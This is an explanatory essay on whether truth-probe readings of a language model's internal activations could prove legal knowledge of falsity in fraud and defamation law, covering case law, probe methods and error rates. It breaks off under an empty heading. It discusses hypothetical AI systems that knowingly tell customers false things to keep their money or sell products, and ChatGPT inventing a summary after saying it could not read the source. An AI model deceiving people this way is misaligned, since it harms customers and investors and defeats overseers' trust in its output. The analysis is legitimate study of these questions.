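# When a language model's internal truth signals could count as legal knowledge that a statement is false

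## What the law means by knowing a statement is false, and what can be read inside a model

Liability for fraud, and in the United States for some kinds of defamation, depends both on whether a statement was false and on whether the speaker knew it was false, doubted it, or had no belief about it. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind that fraud requires *scienter*. Many companies now answer their customers through large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Researchers have trained small classifiers, called truth probes, on the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A truth probe separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. If a probe indicates that a model treated its own statement as false, that looks like evidence of knowledge. Whether a court could use it that way depends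 on what the legal tests require and on what a probe measures.

Suppose a customer asks an investment firm's AI assistant about a fund, and the assistant replies that the fund allows withdrawals at any time. This is false, because a notice in the firm's files has suspended withdrawals. In the versions of this case that follow, the wording of the reply stays the same and only the assistant's internal state changes, such as whether the model had processed the notice and whether anything it computed from the notice affected the reply.

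Judges and legislators wrote the tests for human speakers, so it helps to start with human clerks in the assistant's place. Four clerks could give a customer the same answer even though their knowledge and beliefs differ. The first read the notice that morning and gives the answer anyway. The second has heard a rumor of a suspension and doesn't mention it. The third has no idea whether the answer is true and says whatever will end the call. The fourth relies in good faith on last year's brochure.

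### The legal tests

The English rule comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Parliament had allowed the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company to run its cars by steam, but only with the consent of the Board of Trade. The directors left that condition out of their prospectus, which told investors in February 1883 that the company "has the right to use steam". Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for all but certain portions of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit, the civil claim for fraud. The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable ground for believing the statement, but the House of Lords reversed that decision.

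Lord Herschell, who gave the leading opinion, held that a plaintiff proves fraud by showing that the defendant made a false statement "knowingly", or "without belief in its truth", or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He added that recklessness is a case of missing belief, since a person who does not care whether a statement is true can have no real belief in it. An honest belief therefore defeats a claim of deceit, even if it is not a sensible one. The clerk who wanted to end the call has committed fraud, but the clerk with the old brochure has not, even if he is bad at the job.

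American common law is similar, with one addition. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, and section 526 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives three forms of scienter. In two of them, as paraphrased in a Varsity Tutors bar examination guide, the speaker "knows the matter is not as represented" or lacks the confidence in its accuracy that the statement conveys. In the third, the speaker knows that he lacks the basis he claims to have. William Prosser and Page Keeton write in their treatise on torts that such a speaker deceives the listener about how much he knows, whatever he believes about the fact itself. The Nebraska Supreme Court quoted the passage in *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*. The third form would cover a clerk who believes the fund is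 open but says he has just checked when he has not.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on Section 526 as recently as 2023, in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.*, to interpret the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the federal government. The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the Court found that all three depend on what the defendant thought and believed. Reckless disregard covers defendants who are "conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that their claims are false and submit them anyway.

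Securities law emphasizes intent to deceive. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) arose from a brokerage whose president had taken customers' money for escrow accounts that did not exist. The customers sued the firm's auditors for negligence, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the president's rule that nobody else could open his mail, and that the rule would have led to the fraud. They expressly disclaimed any charge that the auditors had committed deliberate fraud. The Court held that negligence could not support a private claim for damages under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plaintiff must show scienter, which the Court defined as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) applied the same requirement to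 suits by the SEC under those provisions, but did not extend it to two provisions of the Securities Act of 1933.

A footnote in *Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness could suffice. Many courts have since accepted a severe form of recklessness, according to the National Law Review's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* (2024). The defendant's conduct must be "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" and must present a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or must have noticed because it was so obvious. The article considers whether a person who drafts disclosure documents with AI is reckless, but it does not settle whether the AI itself can act with scienter.

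In American defamation law the corresponding term is *actual malice*. The U.S. Supreme Court introduced it in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) for claims by public officials, and later extended it to public figures. The plaintiff must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or published it with "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not". Despite its name, the standard does not concern spite. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) the Court explained that a publisher is reckless if it in fact "entertained serious doubts" about the truth. Failure to investigate is not enough alone, even if a prudent publisher would have investigated.

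In criminal law, the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute drafted by the American Law Institute, treats a person as acting knowingly with respect to a circumstance when "he is aware" that it exists. Awareness of a high probability also counts, unless the person actually believes the opposite. This provision underlies much of the American law on willful blindness, in which a person suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. A person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who fails to notice a risk he should have noticed is only negligent, so the difference between recklessness and negligence in the Code again depends on what the person was aware of.

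Section 2 of the United Kingdom's *Fraud Act 2006* sets the lowest threshold of knowledge in this group. The maker of the statement need only know that it "is, or might be, untrue or misleading", so the clerk who had heard the rumor could meet it. Parliament balanced this by also requiring dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss. The Act's explanatory notes describe an old test of dishonesty under which defendants had to realize that ordinary people would think their conduct dishonest. Criminal Defence Barrister's *Fraud by false representation* explains that English courts have since dropped that element and now apply the standards of ordinary honest people, whether or not the defendant shares them.

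Under the same section, a person can commit the offense by submitting a false statement to a machine with no human at the other end. The notes give the example of entering a number into a card terminal. This provision covers machines as recipients of false statements, but the maker of the statement is still "the person making it", and the Act has no rule for a reply that software composes.

| Area and test | Least state of mind about falsity that suffices | Purpose or other fault also required |
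|---|---|---|
| Deceit in England: *Derry v Peek* | No honest belief that the statement is true | Intention that people act on the statement |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation in the US: Restatement section 526 | Less confidence than the speaker conveys, or knowledge that the claimed basis is missing | Intention that the listener rely on the statement |
| False claims on the US government: *Schutte* | Consciousness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of falsity | No specific intent to defraud |
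| US securities fraud: *Hochfelder* | Intent to deceive; many courts accept extreme recklessness | Contained in the intent to deceive |
| Defamation of US public officials and figures: actual malice | Serious doubts about the truth | None; ill will is irrelevant |
| *Model Penal Code*, "knowingly" | Awareness of a high probability, without a belief to the contrary | Varies with the offense |
| *Model Penal Code*, "recklessly" | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Varies with the offense |
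| UK criminal fraud: *Fraud Act 2006*, section 2 | Knowledge that the statement might be untrue or misleading | Dishonesty, and intent to gain or to cause loss |

An honest mistake, even a careless one, generally does not meet any test in the table. The main challenge to this rule comes from securities cases, where a danger may be so obvious that a court will not accept that the defendant missed it. Even in those cases, the standard is that the defendant must have been aware of it.

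### How courts establish what a speaker believed

Courts cannot observe a belief, so they infer it, and *Derry v Peek* shows how. Lord Herschell tested the directors' account of what they had believed by asking whether a reasonable man in their position, with their information, would have been likely to believe it. He counted it against them that all but one had improperly taken money from the company's promoters. In their favour, he considered that the trial judge, who had watched them testify, thought them truthful, and that a general who plainly knew the terms of the Act had described the company's powers in the same inaccurate way in a report to the Board of Trade. Lord Halsbury agreed with the result but was uneasy about the evidence. He would have liked to hear from the person who drafted the prospectus, and to know what the directors discussed when they changed its wording to give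 such prominence to the power to use steam.

The test formally excludes unreasonableness, but poor grounds for a belief can still be evidence that the speaker did not hold it. Lord Herschell wrote that a belief may be so "destitute of all reasonable foundation" that the court concludes nobody held it.

William Derry knew that the Act required the Board's consent, but his testimony, fairly read, was that he did not think of this requirement when the prospectus went out, because he assumed that consent would be given as a matter of course. The House accepted that he honestly believed the statement. Information that would have corrected the prospectus was therefore somewhere in his memory, but that did not make him a liar. The case shows that a person can possess a fact that contradicts his statement without knowing that the statement is false. It is limited support for this point, because Derry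 also had a reason for thinking the missing detail unimportant, and a man who had simply forgotten the condition might have had a harder time at trial.

Modern courts rely heavily on documents for the same purpose. The pharmacies in *Schutte* had reported their retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as "usual and customary", although most of their customers allegedly paid lower, price-matched amounts. They argued that an objectively reasonable reading of the phrase permitted this. The Court refused to consider readings that the pharmacies had neither believed nor had reason to believe when they submitted the claims. *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* (2023), a summary by the American Law Institute, describes the evidence against them, which included notices to the pharmacies that the phrase meant the discounted prices and executives' worries that state agencies would find out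 about the discounts. In the fund example, the comparable documents would be the suspension notice, a log of who or what had opened it, and any message about how to answer customers who asked.

### Knowing and intending

Knowing that a statement is false is different from intending to do something with it, and the law treats several such intentions separately. One is the intention that the audience act on the statement. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the Court of Appeal listed this as something the plaintiff must prove in addition to the defendant's knowledge. Another is the intention to profit or to do harm. In deceit, Lord Herschell held, the motive does not matter once the plaintiff has proved fraud, and it is no defense that the speaker meant no injury. Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, however, the prosecution must prove an intention to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of one.

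The phrase "intent to deceive" causes the most confusion, because it can mean either a separate aim or simply asserting what one does not believe. This ambiguity was the central issue in *Nielsen v. Adams*. Orlene Adams was selling a house in Nebraska, and a buyer asked whether she had experienced water problems elsewhere in the basement. "Absolutely not," she replied. A month after he moved in, spring rains flooded the basement, and behind the paneling he found wall studs that had rotted over years. The trial judge told the jury to decide whether Adams knew her statement was false or was reckless about it, and then, separately, whether she intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth. The jury found for Adams. The Nebraska Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the two items were the same requirement and that a jury might wrongly look for something extra.

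That is one state's law. Near the end of the opinion, the judges also remark that deceiving someone establishes scienter even if the defendant was unaware of the deception, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of what they wrote. *Hochfelder* includes intent in its definition of scienter, and the *Model Penal Code* separates knowledge from purpose, which it defines for conduct and results as a "conscious object". So, depending on the claim, a claimant against the investment firm might have to prove only that someone knew the answer was false, or might also have to prove intent. A truth probe is at most evidence about knowledge. Even if it indicated that the model treated the reply as false, it would not show that anything in the system was trying to make the customer believe it.

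### Activations and truth probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers, and each list has 5,120 numbers. A person looking at the list would see nothing that resembles a belief.

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements whose truth they can check and label each one true or false. They run the statements through the model and record the activations at a fixed place, such as the full stop at the end of the sentence, in one of the middle layers. Then they fit a classifier to the recorded numbers. The usual form is

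p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where *h* is the list of activations for one statement, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The expression *w·h* means that one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that *p* comes out high for the statements labeled true and low for those labeled false.

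Suppose a model had only three activations, and fitting the probe gave w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.2. For the sentence "Paris is in France", the model computes h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, adding *b* gives 0.9, and the sigmoid of 0.9 gives *p* of about 0.71. For "the fund allows withdrawals at any time", the model computes h = (−1.0, 0.5, 1.0). The weighted sum is −0.8 + 0.15 − 0.4 = −1.05, adding *b* gives −1.25, and *p* is about 0.22. With a cutoff at 0.5, the probe classifies the first sentence as true and the second as false.

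The figure of 0.22 means that the activations fall on the side of a dividing line where most of the false training statements lay. It is not the probability that the fund is open, and without further checks it cannot be treated as the model's degree of confidence either. Researchers label the training statements by what they know about the world, because nobody can label a statement directly by what the model believes. The probe therefore tracks the model's beliefs only as far as the model had the facts right, so careful studies use simple facts that the model is likely to have learned.

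### Error rates

Investigators who want to use a probe to find answers that a model treated as false need to know how often the probe errs. Researchers commonly report two figures.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every true statement scores higher than every false one. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 and two false ones score 0.4 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one true and one false statement. The probe ranks five of them correctly and gets one wrong, where the true statement scores 0.3 and the false one 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

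The false-positive rate is the share of true statements that the probe flags as false, and it depends on where the cutoff is set. With the cutoff at 0.5, the probe flags both false statements, but it also flags the true one that scored 0.3, so its false-positive rate is one in three. A probe can have a respectable AUROC and still have a false-positive rate that no court would tolerate, and a reader can't tell this from the AUROC alone.

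A probe's false positives matter more when knowing falsehoods are rare. Suppose that in 100 of the 10,000 answers in the firm's logs, the model made a statement while believing it false. A probe that catches 90 of them and has a false-positive rate of 5 percent will also flag 495 of the other 9,900 answers, so only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged answers will be knowing falsehoods. A civil claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not, and a flag alone would fall well short of that. It could be much stronger evidence when combined with a log showing that the model had processed the suspension notice a moment earlier. The error rates also come from test statements and may not hold for a conversation about fund withdrawals.

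### Interventions and a linear truth direction

A probe can separate true from false statements perfectly and still detect something the model never uses. It can also pick up a feature that merely accompanies truth in the training examples, such as how familiar a sentence sounds. To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers run an intervention, in which they pause the model partway through its computation, change the activations, and let it continue. The simplest change adds a multiple of the probe's direction, replacing *h* with *h* + *αw* for some number *α*. If pushing the activations toward "true" leads the model to affirm a statement it would otherwise have rejected, then whatever lies along that direction can affect what the model does. Careful experimenters also push in random directions, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the output.

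*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is an early and much discussed example. Earlier researchers had trained probes that seemed to detect truth, but critics had shown that some failed on simple sentences containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark therefore built simple datasets, including 1,496 statements about the locations of cities, 354 Spanish-English translations, and 1,980 statements that one number is larger than another. They recorded the activations of LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B on these statements. When they plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, the true and false statements fell into visibly separate groups.

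Their preferred probe takes very little machinery. One averages the activations of all the true statements, averages those of all the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, *θ*, is an arrow pointing from the false group to the true group, and takes the place of *w* in the formula above. (The researchers centered their data first, so they left out the constant *b*.) Probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 92 percent accuracy, which a probe that had learned only about numbers should not be able to do. The researchers also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These generally did poorly at separating truth from falsehood, so plausibility alone does not account for the signal.

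In the same experiments, probes trained on one kind of statement transferred badly to its opposite. The direction that separated true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the one that worked for their negations, such as a statement that a city is *not* in a given country. For "larger than" and "smaller than", the two directions were nearly opposite. Marks and Tegmark favored the explanation that the model represents truth along one direction and other features along others, and that those other features correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the next. They also considered that there might be no truth direction at all, or a separate one for each type of statement. Training on statements together with their opposites improved the probes, as their favored explanation predicts. A probe trained on "the fund allows withdrawals" may therefore give an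 unreliable reading of "the fund has not suspended withdrawals", although a customer would take the two sentences to mean much the same.

The interventions were the more novel part of the study. Marks and Tegmark found a small group of activations where shifting the numbers along the truth direction led the models to treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. This shows a causal effect, not only a correlation. Two limits matter for the fund example. The researchers put the statements into the prompt, so the experiment tested how a model handles claims it reads, and the same direction need not affect what a model itself asserts to a customer. The models were also small and did not have the training that turns a language model into a customer-facing assistant.

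### From a pattern to a state of mind

Suppose the probe has a low false-positive rate on questions about funds and copes with negation, and that shifting the activations changes what the assistant tells customers. The claimant would then have reliable evidence that the activations behind the reply resembled those the model computes for false statements, and that the resemblance affected the output. None of the legal tests mentions either fact. They depend on honest belief (*Derry v Peek*), awareness (the *Model Penal Code*) and serious doubts (the law of actual malice), and each presupposes a speaker who has such mental states.

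A probe provides only indirect evidence, but that alone is not a reason to reject it, because the evidence in *Derry v Peek* was also indirect. Lord Herschell inferred the directors' beliefs from their conduct by relying on "our own experience of the ways of men". He knew firsthand what believing something is like and how people who believe it tend to behave. Judges have no such experience of activations, so someone who offers a reading of 0.22 as proof of knowledge must also argue that a pattern of this sort is a belief or amounts to awareness, and say whose belief it is.

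## The view that only people and companies can know

Some critics of AI and many lawyers think a model is not the kind of thing that can know anything in the legal sense, whatever its internal signals. They think a claimant should ask what the investment firm's staff or the company that built the model knew. They have two separate grounds for this view. One is that models have no mental states. The other is that the tests for fraud and defamation concern only legal persons, meaning human beings, companies and other bodies that can sue and be sued.

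### No mind, or no legal person

The claim that language models cannot lie appears in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a critical paper of January 2026. The argument is that lying requires beliefs, because a liar asserts something he believes to be false. A model computes which words are likely to come next, in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false. On this view, when the assistant tells a customer that a suspended fund is open, it isn't lying, because it has no belief that the fund is suspended.

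*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives this position some support. The Commission writes that current models have no model of the world with which to understand it. Asking a model to explain its answer does not help much, because the explanation comes from the same statistical methods as the answer.

If that is right, no truth probe, however accurate, can be evidence of knowledge. But the Commission does not test this claim, and Marks and Tegmark's experiments fit it poorly, since pushing activations along one direction changed whether small models treated a statement as true. A defender of the claim can reply that a thermostat also has an internal state that tracks temperature and controls the heating, yet nobody thinks it has beliefs. The Commission concedes in a note that looking at the synapses in a person's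 brain would not reveal why that person acted.

The legal argument for this view does not depend on settling this dispute. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin set it out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They think current AI programs lack human-like intentions, but they focus on responsibility. People design, deploy and use these programs, which act on their behalf, so a program resembles an agent that has no intentions but can still do harm. If liability depended on the agent's intentions, a company could escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the people and organizations behind the program by their own conduct.

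In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh, a scholar of free speech law, also focuses on what the company knows. In his view, a company could have actual malice when its program repeats a particular false statement if the company already knew the program was producing it and did not take reasonable steps to block it. For a Google chatbot, this would depend on what Google's people did after they received a complaint.

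Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley were less sure that anyone would be liable. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), they examined defamation, wrongful death, and speech that forms part of a crime, and found many obstacles to holding either a model or the parties behind it responsible. They did not conclude that AI should be immune, and they expected liability to depend heavily on a system's technical details.

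The legal ground for this view is strongest when it rests on the purpose of a finding of scienter. Such a finding leads to damages or punishment, so there must be someone who can pay or serve the sentence. The Law Commission points out that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be sued or prosecuted, and that the question is therefore whether the relevant person had the knowledge. The common law once treated injuries by animals similarly, in an action also called scienter. A dog's owner was liable for a bite if he knew the dog was inclined to bite. The dog's own knowledge was irrelevant, so proof that dogs have beliefs would not have changed the result.

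### The Law Commission's example

The Commission tests the legal position by applying it to an offense under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012. A person commits this offense by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement, either intending to induce someone to enter into certain kinds of financial agreement or being reckless about whether the statement will do so.

In the example, a company lets an autonomous AI system handle all its communications with investors and potential investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements when it makes false statements about the company's products, so it starts making such statements. It writes and sends the messages without human input or review, and no employee knows that the statements are false.

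The Commission does not describe what goes on inside the system. Training might have favored phrases that sell, some of which happen to be false, or the system might compute that a statement is false and produce it anyway. The difference would matter to someone using a truth probe, but on the Commission's analysis the offense does not depend on it, because a prosecutor has to show that the company or a human being had the guilty state of mind.

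The Commission considers the company and assumes, for the sake of argument, that it "made" the statements, which is a large assumption. According to Inforrm, a media law blog, who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement is one of the most difficult open questions for English courts in defamation cases.

Even with that assumption, actual knowledge is hard to prove, because the company did not read the messages before they went out. Its employees knew that the system was writing to investors, which is not the same as knowing that a particular sentence about a product was false.

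Recklessness looks more promising, since few companies could now claim to be unaware that AI systems make things up. English criminal law usually requires that the defendant was aware of a risk and took it unreasonably. Both are hard to prove. The company was not aware of any particular statement, and it may not have foreseen that this system would learn to mislead people in order to sell, or may have considered the danger but thought it very unlikely. Whether taking the risk was unreasonable would depend on how the developers had trained and tested the system and how the company had deployed it, so a company with many good test results might well be acquitted.

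If both routes fail, nobody has committed the offense, even though investors signed agreements because of false statements. The Commission calls this kind of outcome a *liability gap*, meaning that no natural or legal person is liable for what the AI system did.

A salesman who discovered that false claims sold more products, and kept making them, would be guilty, and rules of imputation might extend his guilt to the company. When an AI system takes his place, there is no guilty individual, and most rules on corporate crime require one. Even the recent offense of failing to prevent fraud applies where an employee or other relevant person has committed a fraud.

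The size of the gap depends mainly on how specific the company's awareness has to be. If it is enough to be aware that the system will sometimes send investors something false, almost any company that uses such a system meets that part of the test, and the trial will be about whether the risk was a reasonable one to take. If the company must have been aware of this kind of falsehood about this kind of product, far fewer prosecutions will succeed. The Commission does not choose between these readings. It says only that recklessness "may be difficult to establish", and it cites one academic, Mark Dsouza, who believes criminal law can already cope with AI, at least in the medium term.

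The Commission also does not assume that every gap in liability needs filling. People and companies already cause some harm for which nobody is liable, and the question is whether a particular gap defeats the purpose of the law. A radical solution would be to give some AI systems legal personality. This would remove the legal ground for the view that only people and companies can know, because a court could examine the state of mind of a new defendant, the AI system itself. Anyone who thinks that models have no mental states would still say that it knew nothing. The Commission warns that developers could use such systems as "liability shields", and it doubts that current systems are advanced enough to qualify for legal personality.

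### Walters v. OpenAI

American courts have dealt with the issue mainly in defamation cases. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes one that began in May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about firearms, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. After he tried the link twice more, it produced a summary falsely stating that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon realized the summary was wrong, and Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

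Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. She gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a system it knew would make mistakes. Cason replied that this standard would impose strict liability, not negligence, because no amount of care could satisfy it (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would follow. He also had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who said the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors.

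Walters was a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he could have done so by showing that OpenAI was aware it was likely circulating false information. Cason looked for that awareness in people. According to AEI, she held that Walters had not shown how anyone at the company could have told that this particular answer was likely to be wrong. Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes in general was not enough. Walters lost on the same distinction between general and specific awareness that makes recklessness hard to prove in the Law Commission's example.

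OpenAI had taken this line from early in the case, arguing in an earlier filing that it "had no knowledge of Plaintiff" or of the specific statements. Later, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, it told the court that the outcome would be the same for a newspaper, book or blog. That comparison is weak on the question of fault. A plaintiff can ask what the writer of a newspaper article believed, but the statements about Walters had no such writer, so he could look for evidence of belief only in the model, if anywhere.

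ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not read the document and then summarized it, which is some evidence about whether the model knew it had no basis for the summary. A clerk who did this would be claiming a basis for his statement that he knew he lacked. Section 526 of the Restatement treats that as a form of scienter. The section concerns fraud, not defamation, but the parallel shows how much the choice of defendant matters. Cason treated ChatGPT's remark that it could not read the document as a warning to Riehl, relevant to what a reasonable reader would believe. She did not consider it as evidence of what the speaker knew, because she treated OpenAI as the speaker.

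*Walters* is weak support for any general rule. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, the only reader disbelieved the statement, and the decision comes from a single trial court. Goldman, who calls the lawsuit terrible, thinks the opinion gives only limited guidance. He also reads the opinion as implying that steps to reduce errors always rule out actual malice. That rule would be too broad, because a company can work hard to reduce errors in general and still know that one statement is false.

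### Starbuck v. Google

In *Walters*, the company had no notice. According to Goldman, Walters had not even made the retraction request that Georgia law requires for punitive damages. By contrast, Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that he complained to Google repeatedly. He sued in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from Google's AI tools, including statements that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Google does not claim that the outputs are true. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

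Surviving a motion to dismiss is a modest victory. Adams had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations, and in Delaware a claim survives if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Walters survived a motion to dismiss too. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the Georgia court denied OpenAI's motion without explanation, and OpenAI later won.

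Adams agreed with Cason about whose state of mind counts. When the defendant is an institution, Delaware precedent requires the plaintiff to prove actual malice by the people responsible for the publication. Starbuck will therefore have to prove actual malice by individuals at Google, rather than by Google as an organization.

Notice mattered because it could connect those individuals to the falsehoods. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 outputs came after them, between August 14 and October 17. The court had not been given copies of the letters, but Adams considered it possible that they listed the same false statements and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people could have acted and did nothing. Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers, not engineers. Adams was not convinced that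 the legal department had no responsibility for the outputs, since managing such tools is "certainly a team effort". Starbuck had also complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, mainly about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. Adams did not disregard those posts, though they are less closely connected to the later outputs.

Starbuck also claims that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. Adams would not rule out that the AI can examine its own programming, "therefore knows" that someone engineered it to defame, and reported this accurately.

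That is the closest either judge came to crediting a machine with knowledge. But the AI's supposed knowledge would matter only as evidence of what people at Google had done, much like the knowledge of an employee who testifies against the company. It would be poor evidence, because the Law Commission's warning about models that explain themselves applies here, and Starbuck's complaint is that these tools invent things.

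Adams also thought Starbuck's allegation that the AI invents its sources helped his case, because courts have treated fabrication as a sign of actual malice. That inference is sound for a human reporter, who knows when he has made up a source. It is harder to apply to a company whose model invents the sources, because nobody at Google may have known about a particular one. If the model's own state does not count, the fabrication alone is weak evidence of malice. It would be stronger evidence if Google's staff had known about the invented sources and done nothing about them.

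### Where objective standards stop

Ayres and Balkin propose holding companies to objective standards, which depend on conduct rather than belief. A company might have to take reasonable care or be strictly liable for certain harms. For defamation, they compare a harmful AI program to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist.

This approach works well for negligence. In the fund example, a court could ask whether the firm tested the assistant, gave it access to current notices, and had a procedure for correcting mistakes. The court would not need to decide what the assistant believed, so it could avoid unsettled questions about minds. *Walters* shows that such a claim still requires real evidence. Goldman adds that a standard based on industry practice favors OpenAI, because OpenAI largely sets the practice. But a better-prepared claimant could call an expert.

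Claims that require scienter are different, because an objective standard would abolish the requirement. The House of Lords in *Derry v Peek* and the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hochfelder* both refused to accept carelessness in place of scienter. Parliament wrote knowledge and recklessness into section 89, and a court cannot remove them just because the defendant used software.

Actual malice is even harder to replace because it is a constitutional rule. Ayres and Balkin answer that the rule protects people from being frightened out of discussing public affairs, whereas a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened. This argument is persuasive about the program but less so about the company, which might respond to a stricter rule by blocking all answers about public figures, to the detriment of users who want accurate ones. So far, both Cason and Adams have applied the ordinary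 test.

Ayres and Balkin also mention a second objective standard, under which the law presumes that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. This might help a prosecutor show that a company meant investors to rely on its messages. It does not help prove knowledge of falsity, because the presumption infers intent from what the defendant already knew. If nobody at the firm knew that the assistant was giving customers a false answer, the presumption cannot supply that knowledge.

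Supporters of the view can accept this result. They can say that the customer should sue for negligence, and that regulators or Parliament should deal with whatever negligence law doesn't cover. But the view then treats two different cases alike. In one, the assistant gives a false answer because nobody gave it the suspension notice. In the other, it has processed the notice and its activations mark the answer as false, but it gives the answer anyway because customers who hear it keep their money in the fund. If the staff were equally careful and equally ignorant in both cases, neither firm has committed fraud on this view. Someone who thinks fraud law is for punishing guilty people will agree, since nobody in the second firm is guiltier than anyone in the first. The result is harder to accept for someone who thinks the law should also protect customers from statements that the speaker's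 own records and computations contradict.

### When someone has read the probe

On this view, a truth probe is still useful as a warning to the people in charge. Suppose the firm runs a probe on the assistant's replies, and on Monday a compliance officer receives an alert that the answer about withdrawals scores as false. She opens the file, finds the suspension notice and does nothing. On Tuesday the assistant gives another customer the same answer. The officer now knows that the answer is false, and a claimant can argue that her knowledge is the firm's. This argument doesn't depend on whether the model believed anything, because the alert serves only to warn the officer, as a customer's letter of complaint could have done.

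An alert from a probe could give a company better notice than a letter. Starbuck's letters could notify Google only of statements that its tools had already produced. A probe can flag a reply before it reaches the customer, and a person who saw the flag would then be aware of that specific output. Walters could not prove that anyone at OpenAI had that awareness.

An officer can see an alert without knowing that the answer is false. If only about 15 percent of flagged answers are knowing falsehoods, as in the earlier calculation, one flag alone may give the officer reason to check, but not necessarily serious doubts. The absence of an alert could also help the firm by supporting its staff's claim that they honestly believed the answer. The answer could still be false, because a probe of this kind can miss falsehoods that the model treats as true, such as an answer based on last year's brochure.

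If an alert goes into a log that nobody opens, it doesn't prove that anyone knew the statement was false. This gives companies a reason not to look, although the law on willful blindness may limit that advantage. AEI describes actual malice as a question about the defendant's state of mind when the falsehood is published, so a reading of the model's internal signals that the claimant's expert obtains during the lawsuit comes too late to show what anyone at the company knew. The reading could still support a negligence claim by showing that the company could have run a check that would have caught the false answer.

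## The view that knowledge is attributed from what a system can do

If only people and companies can know things, the investment firm did not know about the suspension unless an employee had read the notice or an alert from the probe. Some writers would say that the assistant knew anyway, because it could find the notice and use it whenever a customer asked. They treat knowledge as a status assigned to a person or system because of what it can do and how it behaves. On their view, a claimant would not have to find a belief inside the model or prove that it has a mind.

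### Chopra and White's four conditions

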